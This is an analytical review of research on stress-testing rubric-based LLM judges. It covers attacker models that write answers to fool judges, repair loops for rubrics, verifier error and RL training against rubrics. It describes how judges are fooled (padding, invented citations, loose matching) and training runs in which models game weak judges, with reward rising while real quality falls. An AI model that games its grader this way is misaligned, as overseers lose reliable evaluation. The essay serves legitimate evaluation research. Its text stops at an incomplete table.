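The constrained setting allowed no loss of alpha on the development split, the part of the data used to choose among repairs. Yet the reported alpha fell on all four datasets, by 0.010 to 0.018. The flip rate also got worse on all four, rising from 26.3% to 27.4% on average, while stability under paraphrase improved slightly, from 0.597 to 0.609. The reported figures therefore don't support Roy and colleagues' claim that the constrained version is a strict improvement on the original, meaning that it lowers VFR without making anything else worse.

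Chance in the selection could explain the fall in alpha. Suppose a repair really lowers a criterion's alpha by 0.01, and the measured change varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.02. The repair will appear to cause no loss, and so pass the test, about 31% of the time, but the loss will reappear on new data. The loop may also have combined the three measures of reliability in a way that let better stability under paraphrase make up for lower agreement. The repaired rubrics also contain 18 criteria on average instead of 20, and dropping two could change the average alpha.

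A second experiment casts more doubt on the limit. Roy and colleagues also ran the loop on rubrics whose criteria they had selected for their fit with the preference data, and these rubrics kept all 20 criteria. The constrained repair was meant to protect agreement, but it lowered the average alpha from 0.499 to 0.468, slightly more than the unconstrained repair, which lowered it to 0.474. The constrained repair reduced VFR from 43.2% to about 38%, half the reduction in the main results.

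The missing criteria could also explain part of the fall in VFR. If the two had average VFRs, losing them would leave the overall average unchanged. At most, if every attack on those two had succeeded, losing them would lower the average from 46.4% to 40.4% without any rewording, which is more than half of the fall but not all of it.

### Whether the attacks were new

The loop measures repairs on held-out samples in steps 1 and 5 and uses those measurements to decide which versions to keep. No separate set of attacks for the final VFR appears in the algorithm or the audit protocol, so the published procedure doesn't establish that the final VFR used different attacks from those used for selection. The fall in alpha suggests that at least the final agreement figures came from data outside the development split, but there are other possible explanations, and alpha doesn't involve attacks.

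How much this matters depends on how many attacks the loop used to compare versions. If ten repairs of one criterion all had a true VFR of 40%, and the loop tested each with 500 attacks and picked the lowest result, that result would average about 36.6%. With 100 attacks each, it would average about 32.5%. Averaging over 18 criteria wouldn't remove this error, because selection lowers the measured VFR for every criterion. Reusing 500 attacks would exaggerate the improvement by a few points, while reusing a much smaller set could account for most of the improvement.

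It also matters whether the attacker wrote new answers after the repair. The attacker's prompt contains the criterion, so repeating the full protocol on a repaired criterion would produce attacks on the new wording. But measuring the repaired criterion "on held-out samples" could also mean rescoring attacks written for the old wording, which would be much easier to resist because they weren't designed to get around the new clause.

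Even entirely new attacks would resemble the old ones, because the packet that guided the repairs already contained answers written to exploit the criterion, and the audit uses the same six approaches throughout. VFR also comes from only one judge, DeepSeek-V3. At best, the result shows that a repair works on new answers from a familiar attacker, scored by the same judge. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker might find exploits that theirs missed.

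### Did the judge just become stricter?

VFR would fall if the repaired judge detected exploits better, but also if it scored every answer lower. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how often good answers score 7 or more before and after the repair, which the results don't include. The study's preference test compares two answers, so it wouldn't detect a judge that marked both down by two points.

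One published example is a reasoning criterion that originally had no numerical scale. The repaired version includes the instruction "Score 1–5" and caps the score at 2 for a contradiction. But the audit uses a scale from 0 to 10 and counts an attack as successful only at 7 or above. A judge that followed the scale in the repaired criterion could never give a 7, so the VFR would be zero however easily attacks fooled it. A judge could also convert its scores correctly to the 0–10 scale, and the example doesn't show how often either happened. An audit of this kind should remove any scale from the criterion's wording or make it match the scale in the judge's prompt.

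An applicability gate could also lower VFR without making the judge better at recognising padding. For example, it could give zero to a program that nobody requested, which would correct a real fault but not the one that do-not-reward clauses address.

### No figures for single edits

The 10-point fall can't be credited to do-not-reward clauses, caps or any other single edit. The reported VFRs are averages over whole rubrics, whose criteria can each have a different combination of edits, and the examples of repaired wording come without scores. The loop first tests each edit alone, so Roy and colleagues must have seen how do-not-reward clauses compare with caps or anchors, but they didn't publish that comparison.

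The study also has no neutral rewording for comparison. Its measure of stability under paraphrase was only about 0.6, where 1 would mean that paraphrasing never changed how the judge ranked the answers, so a paraphrase with the same meaning might also change VFR.

A better experiment would compare at least four versions of each criterion: the original, a paraphrase, the original plus a plain instruction to grade strictly, and the original plus one edit. The same judge would score new attacks and a set of good answers with each version. If the strict instruction lowered VFR as much as the edit did, but led the judge to fail more of the good answers, that would justify the edit's extra length.

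### Why precise criteria were easier to fool

Before any repair, the original rubrics did worse than some much simpler or narrower ones.

| Method | Type of criteria | VFR |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | Mostly tied to individual prompts | 29.7% |
| AgentEval | Helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance | 33.0% |
| CritiQ | Mostly broad qualities, such as coherence | 43.9% |
| PReMISE, original | Specific, reusable requirements | 46.4% |
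| AutoRule | Detailed rules, often several in one | 50.2% |
| Inverse CAI | Short statements of preference | 51.7% |

Roy and colleagues' explanation is that precise wording gives the attacker something definite to imitate. A criterion like "helpfulness" covers so many kinds of answer that an attacker has trouble finding one that scores high and clearly violates the criterion. Auto-Rubric's criteria are also difficult to attack, but because they apply to only 3% of UltraFeedback prompts on average.

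This explanation fits AgentEval but not CritiQ, whose criteria are about as broad. CritiQ's only criterion on HH-RLHF is "safety", yet its VFR there was 54.0%, the same as for the original PReMISE rubric. Vague wording evidently doesn't generally protect a judge.

The way the audit counts exploits could also make precise criteria look worse than they are. Many of the PReMISE criteria concern form, such as answering in the first sentence or using labelled sections. A false answer that opens with a direct statement meets the first of these, so a judge that gives it 8 has applied the criterion correctly. But the verifier is instructed to mark an answer as exploiting if it contains any of several warning signs, including invented authorities, without having to decide whether the sign is relevant to the criterion. If the false answer cites an invented expert, it adds to the VFR of a criterion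 about opening sentences.

The broad criterion "accuracy", by contrast, gives the judge grounds to mark an answer down for the invented expert. So the comparison may partly reflect what the criteria cover rather than how precisely they are worded. If an answer truly meets a criterion about form, rewording that criterion is the wrong fix. The rubric needs a separate criterion for accuracy, and a cap on the total score so that good form can't make up for a false claim.

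To test the wording itself, a study would need to attack both a vague and a precise version of the same standard, such as "Shows good reasoning ability" and the observable version that Roy and colleagues wrote.

### A verifier checked on 42 answers

The accuracy of VFR depends on the labels used to compute it. Roy and colleagues checked the verifier on 42 answers that had all scored at least 7, of which 25 came from the attacker and 17 were ordinary model answers. The three annotators agreed fairly well (alpha 0.730).

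The counts given earlier (16 of 19 exploitative answers caught and 6 of 23 genuine ones wrongly flagged) give a precision of 72.7% and a recall of 84.2%. Because there are so few answers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 52% to 87% for precision and from 62% to 94% for recall.

The precision figure also covers a different mix of answers than VFR does. VFR counts only attacks, while 17 of the 42 answers used for precision were ordinary ones. The other 25 came from the attacker, and 19 of those were exploitative and six were genuine. If the verifier's six false alarms were all on the attacker's genuine answers, its precision on attacks would still be 72.7%. If they were all on ordinary answers, it would be 100%. The published totals don't show how the false alarms were split, so the precision on attacks could be anywhere in that range.

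Roy and colleagues describe VFR as a lower bound on how exploitable a criterion is. VFR does leave out attacks the attacker didn't write, but the verifier's false alarms inflate it, so the true rate for the attacks the attacker did write could be lower than reported.

A comparison before and after repair can still be informative when a fair number of labels are wrong, provided that the verifier makes the same mistakes both times. If it always missed 16% of exploits, the measured fall in VFR would be slightly too small. But the comparison can mislead if the error rate changes. Suppose 50% of attempts fool the judge both before and after a repair, but the verifier catches 84% of these before and only 70% after, because attacks on the new wording are subtler. The measured VFR would fall from 42% to 35% even though the judge was just as easy to fool.

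VFR relies on two evaluators, the judge and the verifier, and Roy and colleagues report it for only one pairing. Other research on attacked answers gives good reason for caution about relying on one pairing, although it concerns safety testing rather than quality rubrics. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) used 6,642 human-checked labels to audit judges that decide whether a model's answer is harmful. They found that the judges often did little better than chance, because attacks and different models produce unfamiliar kinds of text. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) tests open-source security scanners and finds that replacing the evaluator can substantially change the reported success rate, even when the attacks and outputs stay the same.

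### How many attacks a comparison needs

A developer who wants to repeat this test on a single criterion needs enough attacks to distinguish a VFR of 46.4% from one of 36.0%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent attempts per version:

$$n=\frac{(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value $z_{0.975}=1.96$ allows a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and $z_{0.80}=0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The numbers are

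$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.2487+0.2304)}{0.104^2}\approx 348.$$

The developer would need about 350 attacks on each wording, old and new. The 500 attempts in PReMISE are enough for this, even for a single criterion. Detecting the larger fall to 29.9% would take about 130 attacks per version. With 50 per version, the fall would have to be about 25.5 points for the same chance of detection, so a test this small will usually miss an improvement as large as the one Roy and colleagues report.

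Attacks on the same user prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they aren't independent, and five of them provide less information than five attacks on different prompts. If 500 attempts covered 100 prompts, with five attempts per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between attempts on the same prompt, they would provide about as much information as 227 independent attempts. Using many prompts with one attack each is better. Testing both versions of the criterion on the same prompts also helps, because it keeps differences between prompts from obscuring the effect of the wording.

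Running more attacks reduces only random error. It won't correct for a verifier that keeps mislabelling a certain style or a judge that uses the wrong scale.

### Choosing between ordinary answers

Roy and colleagues also checked whether each rubric helps a judge pick the preferred answer in ordinary pairs. They derived the rubrics from 1,000 pairs and tested them on other pairs, usually 3,000 per dataset, with three judges and two prompt formats. Each verdict was the majority of five runs. Average accuracy was 65.0% with the original rubrics, 64.9% with the constrained repairs and 64.8% with the unconstrained repairs.

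The repairs therefore barely lowered preference accuracy, but they didn't improve it either. That is unsurprising, since few ordinary answers are written to exploit a rubric and the goal of the loop was to lower VFR.

Roy and colleagues did raise accuracy, to 68.6%, by selecting criteria on which the preferred answer tends to do better. This removes criteria that merely distinguish between the answers in many pairs, like the length criterion mentioned earlier. The selection did little for robustness, though, reducing VFR only from 46.4% to 43.2%.

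The gain looks smaller compared with the results for judges that had no rubric. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four datasets, with a prompt that asks the judge for a single overall verdict.

| Judge | No rubric | Original rubric | Criteria selected by preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% |

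The original rubrics lowered all three judges' accuracy, and the new selection mostly reversed the loss. Much of the loss was on UltraFeedback, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 82.0% without a rubric, 73.4% with the original one and 82.7% after the new selection. On the other three datasets, the new selection raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.8 points.

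## Benchmark comparisons: do repaired rubrics pick the better of two unseen answers?

In PReMISE, repairing policy-level rubrics left the judges' accuracy on ordinary pairs of answers almost unchanged, at about 65%. Repairing prompt-specific rubrics, which can contain the right answer, has raised accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Scoring pairs

Each item in these benchmarks has a prompt and two answers, one known to be better than the other. The judge scores each answer separately against the same rubric, and the pair counts as correct if the better answer gets the higher score. With $s_i^+$ and $s_i^-$ for the scores of the better and worse answers in pair $i$, and half credit for ties, accuracy over $n$ pairs is

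$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+>s_i^-]+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+=s_i^-]\Big).$$

Ties are common when a rubric has only four or five yes-or-no criteria. If every pair tied, accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. An edit can therefore raise accuracy by breaking ties in the right direction, without correcting any pair the judge had ranked wrongly.

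*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used nine sets of answer pairs from three benchmarks. Four sets come from JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one, and one comes from RewardBench, where the worse answer departs subtly from the instructions. The other four come from RM-Bench, the most useful of the three for studying surface markers because it varies style separately from content. It has three styles of both the better and the worse answer to each prompt, which makes nine comparisons per prompt.

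In three of the nine comparisons, the worse answer is written in a more elaborate style than the better one. Those three show whether a rubric stops the judge from rewarding presentation. Yang and colleagues report only the average over all nine, which can hide a preference for more elaborate answers. A judge that always recognised the better answer when the styles matched, but otherwise chose the more elaborate one, would still be right in six of the nine, or 67%.

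### How RubricArmor attacks and repairs a rubric

Yang and colleagues' method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt alone. An attacker then reads the rubric, writes a complete answer that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with that answer. In one example, the rubric checks only the name of France's capital, and an answer names Paris but places it in Asia.

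An attack succeeds when the judge passes the answer on every criterion and another model, the checker, confirms that the alleged defect exists and does substantial harm. The checker sees the prompt, the answer and the allegation, but not the rubric or the scores.

After a successful attack, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would detect this defect and similar ones. RubricArmor accepts the change if the attacker's answer now fails at least one criterion and a review model approves the new rubric. The review model must check that the failure comes from a justified change, that the other valid criteria are intact and that correct alternative answers can still pass. Each criterion must also test one requirement, state the facts needed to judge it and not overlap with the others.

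The process runs for at most seven rounds and stops early if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision, which happened for more than half of the prompts. The rubrics barely grew. On JudgeBench the average went from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, so the improvement doesn't come from adding criteria.

The loop never scores a good answer, so only the reviewer could stop a revision that made a criterion too strict. The same language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main tests) also serves as attacker, checker, repairer and reviewer, so an error it can't detect could get through every stage.

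### Accuracy on the nine sets

The table compares RubricArmor with the unrepaired rubrics it starts from and with ChasingTail, the best of the seven other methods. ChasingTail refines criteria by comparing strong answers. The table also includes a version of RubricArmor in which the attacker doesn't try to write a bad answer. GPT-4.1-mini is the judge throughout.

| Set | Unrepaired | ChasingTail | No adversarial aim | RubricArmor |
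|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench knowledge | 62.01% | 72.40% | 70.45% | 74.03% |
| JudgeBench reasoning | 53.69% | 68.12% | 62.75% | 67.11% |
| JudgeBench maths | 70.56% | 76.67% | 73.33% | 83.33% |
| JudgeBench coding | 69.18% | 67.12% | 71.23% | 72.60% |
| RM-Bench chat | 64.38% | 66.45% | 64.81% | 68.48% |
| RM-Bench maths | 77.59% | 84.58% | 83.23% | 86.23% |
| RM-Bench code | 69.03% | 69.62% | 69.01% | 71.71% |
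| RM-Bench safety | 89.91% | 88.38% | 89.51% | 91.58% |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 74.67% | 72.37% | 70.83% | 78.73% |
| Average of the nine sets | 70.11% | 73.97% | 72.80% | 77.09% |

RubricArmor beats the unrepaired rubrics on all nine sets and every other method on seven. The exceptions are JudgeBench reasoning, where two methods lead by at most one point, and Chat-Hard, where Rubric-ARROW, a small model trained to write rubrics, scores 79.06%. The results have no error margins, and some sets are small. The JudgeBench coding scores are consistent with a set of 73 pairs. If so, RubricArmor's 3.4-point lead over the unrepaired rubrics on that set amounts to about two and a half pairs.

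Without the adversarial aim, the average drops to 72.80%, slightly below ChasingTail. That version also skips the checker's confirmation, so the drop could come from either change or both. In another variant, the model describes a suspected defect but doesn't write an answer that has it. The average drops to 71.69%, and accuracy on Chat-Hard falls to 69.08%, well below that of the unrepaired rubrics. Yang and colleagues suspect that repairs for unconfirmed defects penalise valid answers. This supports the earlier advice to write a false-positive anchor only after seeing answers that the judge wrongly accepted.

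### Better facts or better resistance to style?

The gains are largest, at 12 to 13 points, on JudgeBench's knowledge, reasoning and maths pairs, where the judge mainly needs the right answer. On RM-Bench they range from 1.7 points for safety to 8.6 for maths. The repair therefore seems to work largely by putting correct facts into the rubric. If a criterion gives the solution to a maths problem, for example, a judge can mark answers to it without being able to solve it.

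On JudgeBench, having a stronger model write the rubrics raised accuracy more than attacking and repairing Flash-Lite's rubrics did. The same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, ranked 85.40% of pairs correctly with unrepaired rubrics from the stronger model, GLM-5.1, against 62.10% with Flash-Lite's. Repairing GLM-5.1's rubrics added less than a point. On RM-Bench, though, repair added 2.6 to 5.0 points for each of the five models that wrote rubrics, so its benefit there was not limited to weak rubric writers.

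Some of the RM-Bench gain may come from resistance to style, but the averages can't confirm it. RubricArmor's 68.48% on chat is just above the 67% that a judge could reach even if it always chose the more elaborate answer when the styles differed. A judge that ignored style completely but missed some differences in content could get the same score.

The repaired rubrics also improved the accuracy of judges that had not been used in the repair. Yang and colleagues tested five such models, and accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 3.8 to 5.0 points, compared with 4.8 for the original judge. On JudgeBench it rose by 6.7 to 8.1 points, compared with 11.5 for the original judge, so roughly a third of the original gain depended on the judge used in the repair. PReMISE has no comparable test.

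RubricArmor writes and repairs a separate rubric for each benchmark prompt, but the loop doesn't use the benchmark answers, so only the answers are new to the rubric. The results are therefore evidence for the method rather than for any particular wording.

### Training on RubricArmor's rubrics

Yang and colleagues also used each method's rubrics as the reward to train three small Qwen models on 2,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained models on three general benchmarks. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons (five measures for each of three models). ChasingTail did slightly better in the other two, both raw win rates for the 7-billion-parameter model. When those win rates are corrected for length or style, RubricArmor leads by 1.6 to 1.8 points.

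Even so, length accounts for much of that model's apparent progress. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 11.9 points with RubricArmor's rubrics, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 4.7. The 3-billion-parameter model gained about 8.7 points on both measures, so the repaired rubrics don't always inflate the raw win rate in this way.

The 13 wins out of 15 are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the five measures for each model come from the same trained model. On HealthBench Hard, whose criteria were not used in training, RubricArmor had the highest average for all three models. It ranked first on communication quality for all three, but on accuracy for only one.

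### Requiring the right statement or penalising the wrong one

RubricArmor checks that a bad answer loses marks, but not that a good answer outscores it. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) make that comparison part of the repair in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*. Language models write professional tasks, mostly medical, with rubrics, and another model trains on them. For each task, an attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score high with as little substance as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the other by at least 0.20, a model rewrites the task and the rubric together, up to twice.

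The system keeps repairing the rubric during training. Another model compares the answers without seeing the rubric, and if the rubric's top-scoring answer loses, the system proposes new criteria. It keeps a positive criterion only if the honest answer meets it and the exploiting answer doesn't. For a negative criterion, the reverse must hold.

Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 cases from training in which the top-scoring answer lost such a comparison, and had GPT-5.5 categorize each one. The medical figures below are from the runs aimed at HealthBench Professional. The overall figures also include runs on finance, law, science and consulting.

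| What went wrong | All runs | Medical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised | 33% | 33% |
| Ambiguous wording | 29% | 35% |
| Nothing, because the top-scoring answer was at least as good | 17% | 12% |
| A wrong, outdated or arbitrary criterion | 14% | 9% |
| Fabricated citations | 6% | 10% |
| Essential content missing from the rubric | 1% | 1% |

Ambiguous wording probably contributes to more than 29% of cases. GPT-5.5 had to choose the first category that applied in a fixed order, and unpenalised errors came before ambiguous wording. In about two thirds of the cases in either category, it named the other as its second choice. A typical exploit contains an error that no criterion covers and also benefits from a generous reading of a criterion such as "mentions in some way".

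Loose wording also lowers the scores of good answers. Two equally good medical notes scored 1.00 and 0.68 because one used the criterion's term for a structure and the other used an accepted synonym. One rubric required named studies with sample sizes on a question that no trial had addressed. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, while an honest one that said there were no trials scored 0.14. A clause against unsupported citations would fix only half of that problem, because the rubric must also let the honest answer earn the points.

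No category covers length or formatting, perhaps because the instructions for the comparison that identified the cases give no credit for length, headings or confident tone. Yet where GPT-5.5 found nothing wrong with the rubric's ranking, Dai and colleagues noticed that the comparison tended to favour the longer or tidier answer. As in Yin and colleagues' experiment, telling a judge to ignore length wasn't enough to stop length from affecting its judgments.

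Most of the accepted repairs require a correct statement instead of penalising a wrong one. In the run with a 9-billion-parameter model, 1,175 of 1,451 new criteria (81%) were of this kind. One original criterion gave credit for mentioning why a missed displacement of the collarbone matters. The repaired version requires the answer to say that roughly 30% of such dislocations compress structures in the chest.

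This is an advantage over a do-not-reward clause. An attacker can get around a ban on undiscussed citations by writing another kind of empty answer, but it can't meet the new criterion without stating the fact. However, the instructions partly explain the 81%. The repair prompt describes positive criteria as "the stronger repair" and includes an instruction to write at least one wherever the honest answer has suitable content. The study also doesn't compare positive criteria with clauses that only withhold credit, because its negative criteria are penalties.

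The closest thing to a do-not-reward clause is a note in the tests of new rubrics, which tells the judge that an answer doesn't meet a criterion merely by addressing its topic, restating the request or deferring to guidelines. Even with this note, attackers' answers initially led the honest ones by an average of 0.43 on the 2,796 tasks that the system rewrote in the same run. There was no test without the note, so it may have prevented an even larger lead.

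Positive criteria can also fail, because the fact they require may be wrong. In the runs aimed at ProfBench, a set of professional reports, faulty criteria were the largest category at 32%. A do-not-reward clause can't fail this way because it contains no answer key, and it also works in a policy-level rubric.

In Dai and colleagues' system, a model refined, over seventeen versions, a memo of more general advice for the rubric writer. According to the memo, criteria should avoid verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses" and must state a specific relationship, such as the one between a finding and what it implies. Someone writing a policy-level criterion can require such a relationship without knowing the finding.

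After the rewrites, new attacks led by an average of only 0.01. This somewhat overstates the benefit of repairing the rubrics, because the system kept a rewrite only if it reduced the lead in that same test, and it changed the tasks as well as the rubrics. The attacker also found new loopholes easily, beating the rubric again after its first repair in 247 of 293 cases during training.

The trained model's length-adjusted score on HealthBench Professional was 0.424 with unrepaired rubrics. It rose to 0.506 when the system also improved its instructions for writing tasks and rubrics, and to 0.533 with the attacks and repairs added. The attacks and repairs therefore contributed the smaller part of the improvement, and each figure comes from a single run. Writing tasks such as discharge summaries gained most from the full system, rising from 0.199 to 0.590. Dai and colleagues attribute this to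 the fixed form of these documents, because unrepaired rubrics tend to reward the form without the content.

### When no honest answer can satisfy the request

An unrepaired rubric can also favour the worse answer because it follows the user's request too literally. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) test this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with 169 tasks in which the user demands a conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support. In one, the user asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19 and forbids hedging, but the evidence includes no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to explain that the probability can't be derived.

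A language model sees the question and the evidence and writes a rubric. For the ivermectin question, Claude Sonnet's rubric gave 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for avoiding uncertain language and 20 for stating 0.0%, on the assumption that no trials means no effect. An attacker that had read the rubric answered "0.0%" and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues give each task a certificate, which lists the claims the evidence does and doesn't allow. They count a rubric as exploited if an attacker's answer scores at least as high as a fixed honest answer and a verifier finds that the attacker's answer breaks the certificate. Across 150 tasks and eleven models, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%, but Qin and colleagues chose those tasks because at least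 two of three models had already failed them.

They also tried a generic rubric that asks for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalises hedging. Attackers exploited it on 64% of the difficult tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better with rubrics written for the task. Like Roy and colleagues, Qin and colleagues suspect that attackers can work out what to write from specific criteria. The four most robust models all did better than the generic rubric, so specific wording isn't necessarily a weakness.

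A general instruction telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming helped a little. It reduced exploitation from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Only the Sonnet 5 reduction is statistically significant, and only without correction for the three comparisons. Exploitability also varies a lot by chance between rubrics written from the same prompt. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each difficult task, attackers exploited some but not all of them on 27 of the 45 tasks. A test of a new instruction therefore needs several rubrics per task.

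Rubrics taken directly from the certificates did much better, with no exploits in 45 tasks. They name the honest behaviour they require and veto any unsupported claim. The result is partly circular, because the verifier uses the same certificate to decide whether an answer breaks the rules. But it does show that a rubric can rank the honest answer first on these tasks, provided its author knows which claims the evidence rules out.

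The exploitation rates also depend heavily on the verifier. Qin and colleagues changed only the verifier for 45 attacks on Opus 5's rubrics, keeping the attacks and their scores the same. The rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. All three received the same certificates, and nobody has established which is the most accurate. PReMISE's success rates could also change with a different verifier.

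The generated rubrics did well without an attacker. On 18 of the difficult tasks, a model that never saw the rubric wrote five ordinary answers, and the judge picked the highest-scoring one. The winner was honest in all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer, and the other five tasks had none. A rubric can thus rank ordinary answers correctly and still fail against one written to exploit it, so accuracy on benchmark pairs is limited evidence of resistance to attack. Picking from five answers by a model that isn't learning from its scores also tests a rubric much less than training does.

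## Training runs: what happens when a model is optimised against the repaired rubric

One training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has 300 steps, each with 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, so the judge scores 153,600 answers. The attacker in the PReMISE audit wrote 500 answers per criterion and never saw a score. A model in training receives scores but not the rubric, so it can't plan an exploit, but training can reinforce one it produces by chance.

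The training runs described here all use versions of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the average for the $G$ answers to the same prompt:

$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}r_g.$$

An update makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. An extra point from the judge's bias therefore changes the model as much as an extra point from quality.

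Training is the hardest test of a repaired rubric. A new clause can stop the judge from rewarding one kind of padding, but the model keeps producing variations, and training can reinforce any that earn points without improving the answer.

### How much of the gain is real

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of training against unrepaired rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference judges. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the stronger judge agreed on 92% of each.

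The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the checkpoint 25 steps earlier. With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science.

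The medical model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the scores the weak judge gave it kept rising. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 described why each error happened, and Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the descriptions into three groups:

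- **Partly met compound criteria (36%).** In most of these, the criterion required two things and the answer contained one.
- **Unstated content (35%).** The judge inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a claim without the reason or qualification that the criterion required.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The judge accepted a related idea, or any text on the right topic.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. A rubric author can therefore anticipate them by splitting compound criteria, naming the exact claim and stating that the judge must not infer it, although the study didn't test these edits.

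A better judge is not enough either. Even after training with the stronger judge, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained model improved mostly in completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, but its factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. A judge that applied such a rubric perfectly would still reward material added to meet those criteria.

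### Groups of criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes this mainly to the weighted sum. A reminder to drink water can add as many points as correctly deciding whether the patient needs an ambulance, and the reminder is much easier to produce.

The paper's repair, ProRubric, rewrites each prompt's rubric once, before training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation and turns each group into a short paragraph. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns nothing, whatever else the answer contains. The training judge then returns one yes or no per group.

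Let $I_k$ be the criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ the sum of their original weights (ignoring minus signs) and $W$ the total for all groups. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids the fault in a negative one, and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R=\sum_k\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i.$$

One unmet criterion makes the product zero, so the whole group earns nothing. A failure clause has the same effect, but it is in the text the judge reads rather than in the formula.

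One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Examples of what makes it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Presenting the situation as non-urgent, or not telling the user to avoid food and drink |
| Possible causes | 118 | Listing only harmless causes, or stating a definite diagnosis |
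| Expected examinations | 36 | Leaving out CT scans of both areas |
| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon, or no closing summary of the safety message |

One original criterion gives 7 points for describing whiplash as a common injury. With the weighted sum, mentioning whiplash adds 7/233, or 3% of the maximum, however bad the rest of the answer is. If the repaired rubric puts this criterion in the group on possible causes, mentioning whiplash adds nothing unless the answer meets every other criterion in that group. When it does, mentioning whiplash completes the group and adds 118/233, or 51% of the maximum.

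In general, suppose the answer meets each criterion independently, with probability $p_j$ for criterion $j$. A small increase in $p_i$ then raises the expected reward by that increase times

$$\frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j\ne i}p_j,$$

where the product covers the other criteria in group $k$.

If the model's answers meet each of the four other criteria in the group half the time, the product of those rates is about 0.06. If they meet each one 90% of the time, it is about 0.66. The model therefore gains most by finishing groups it has nearly completed.

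However, the reward still adds the groups' scores together, so an answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three scores 174/233, or 75%. An answer that only tells the user to go to hospital and not to eat or drink might score 25%. Capping the total when an answer misses the emergency would prevent the first result, but ProRubric doesn't do this. ProRubric also adds a new reward for form by requiring a closing summary.

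Grouping relies on the judge to enforce every part of a long compound criterion, which is where Mahmoud and colleagues found the largest share of errors. In the edit test described earlier, partly satisfying a criterion raised the reward by 3.3 points under ProRubric and 2.2 under the weighted sum, which suggests that this is a real problem. Having the judge give a separate verdict on each part, and multiplying the verdicts in code, might be stricter, but none of the experiments tested this.

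The failure clauses did better in the same experiment. The needless high-risk test lowered an answer's reward by 5.8 points under ProRubric but raised it by 0.3 under the additive rubric. But deleting the key advice lowered ProRubric's reward by only 2.2 points, not much more than the 1.0-point change from a paraphrase.

### Appropriateness fell less, but it still fell

The main experiments train Qwen3-4B on medical questions, with the small model Doubao-mini as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores the results on two measures. Coverage is the HealthBench score on criteria written for each prompt, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician-written consensus criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not hidden among other text. Training did not use these consensus criteria.

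The table shows averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
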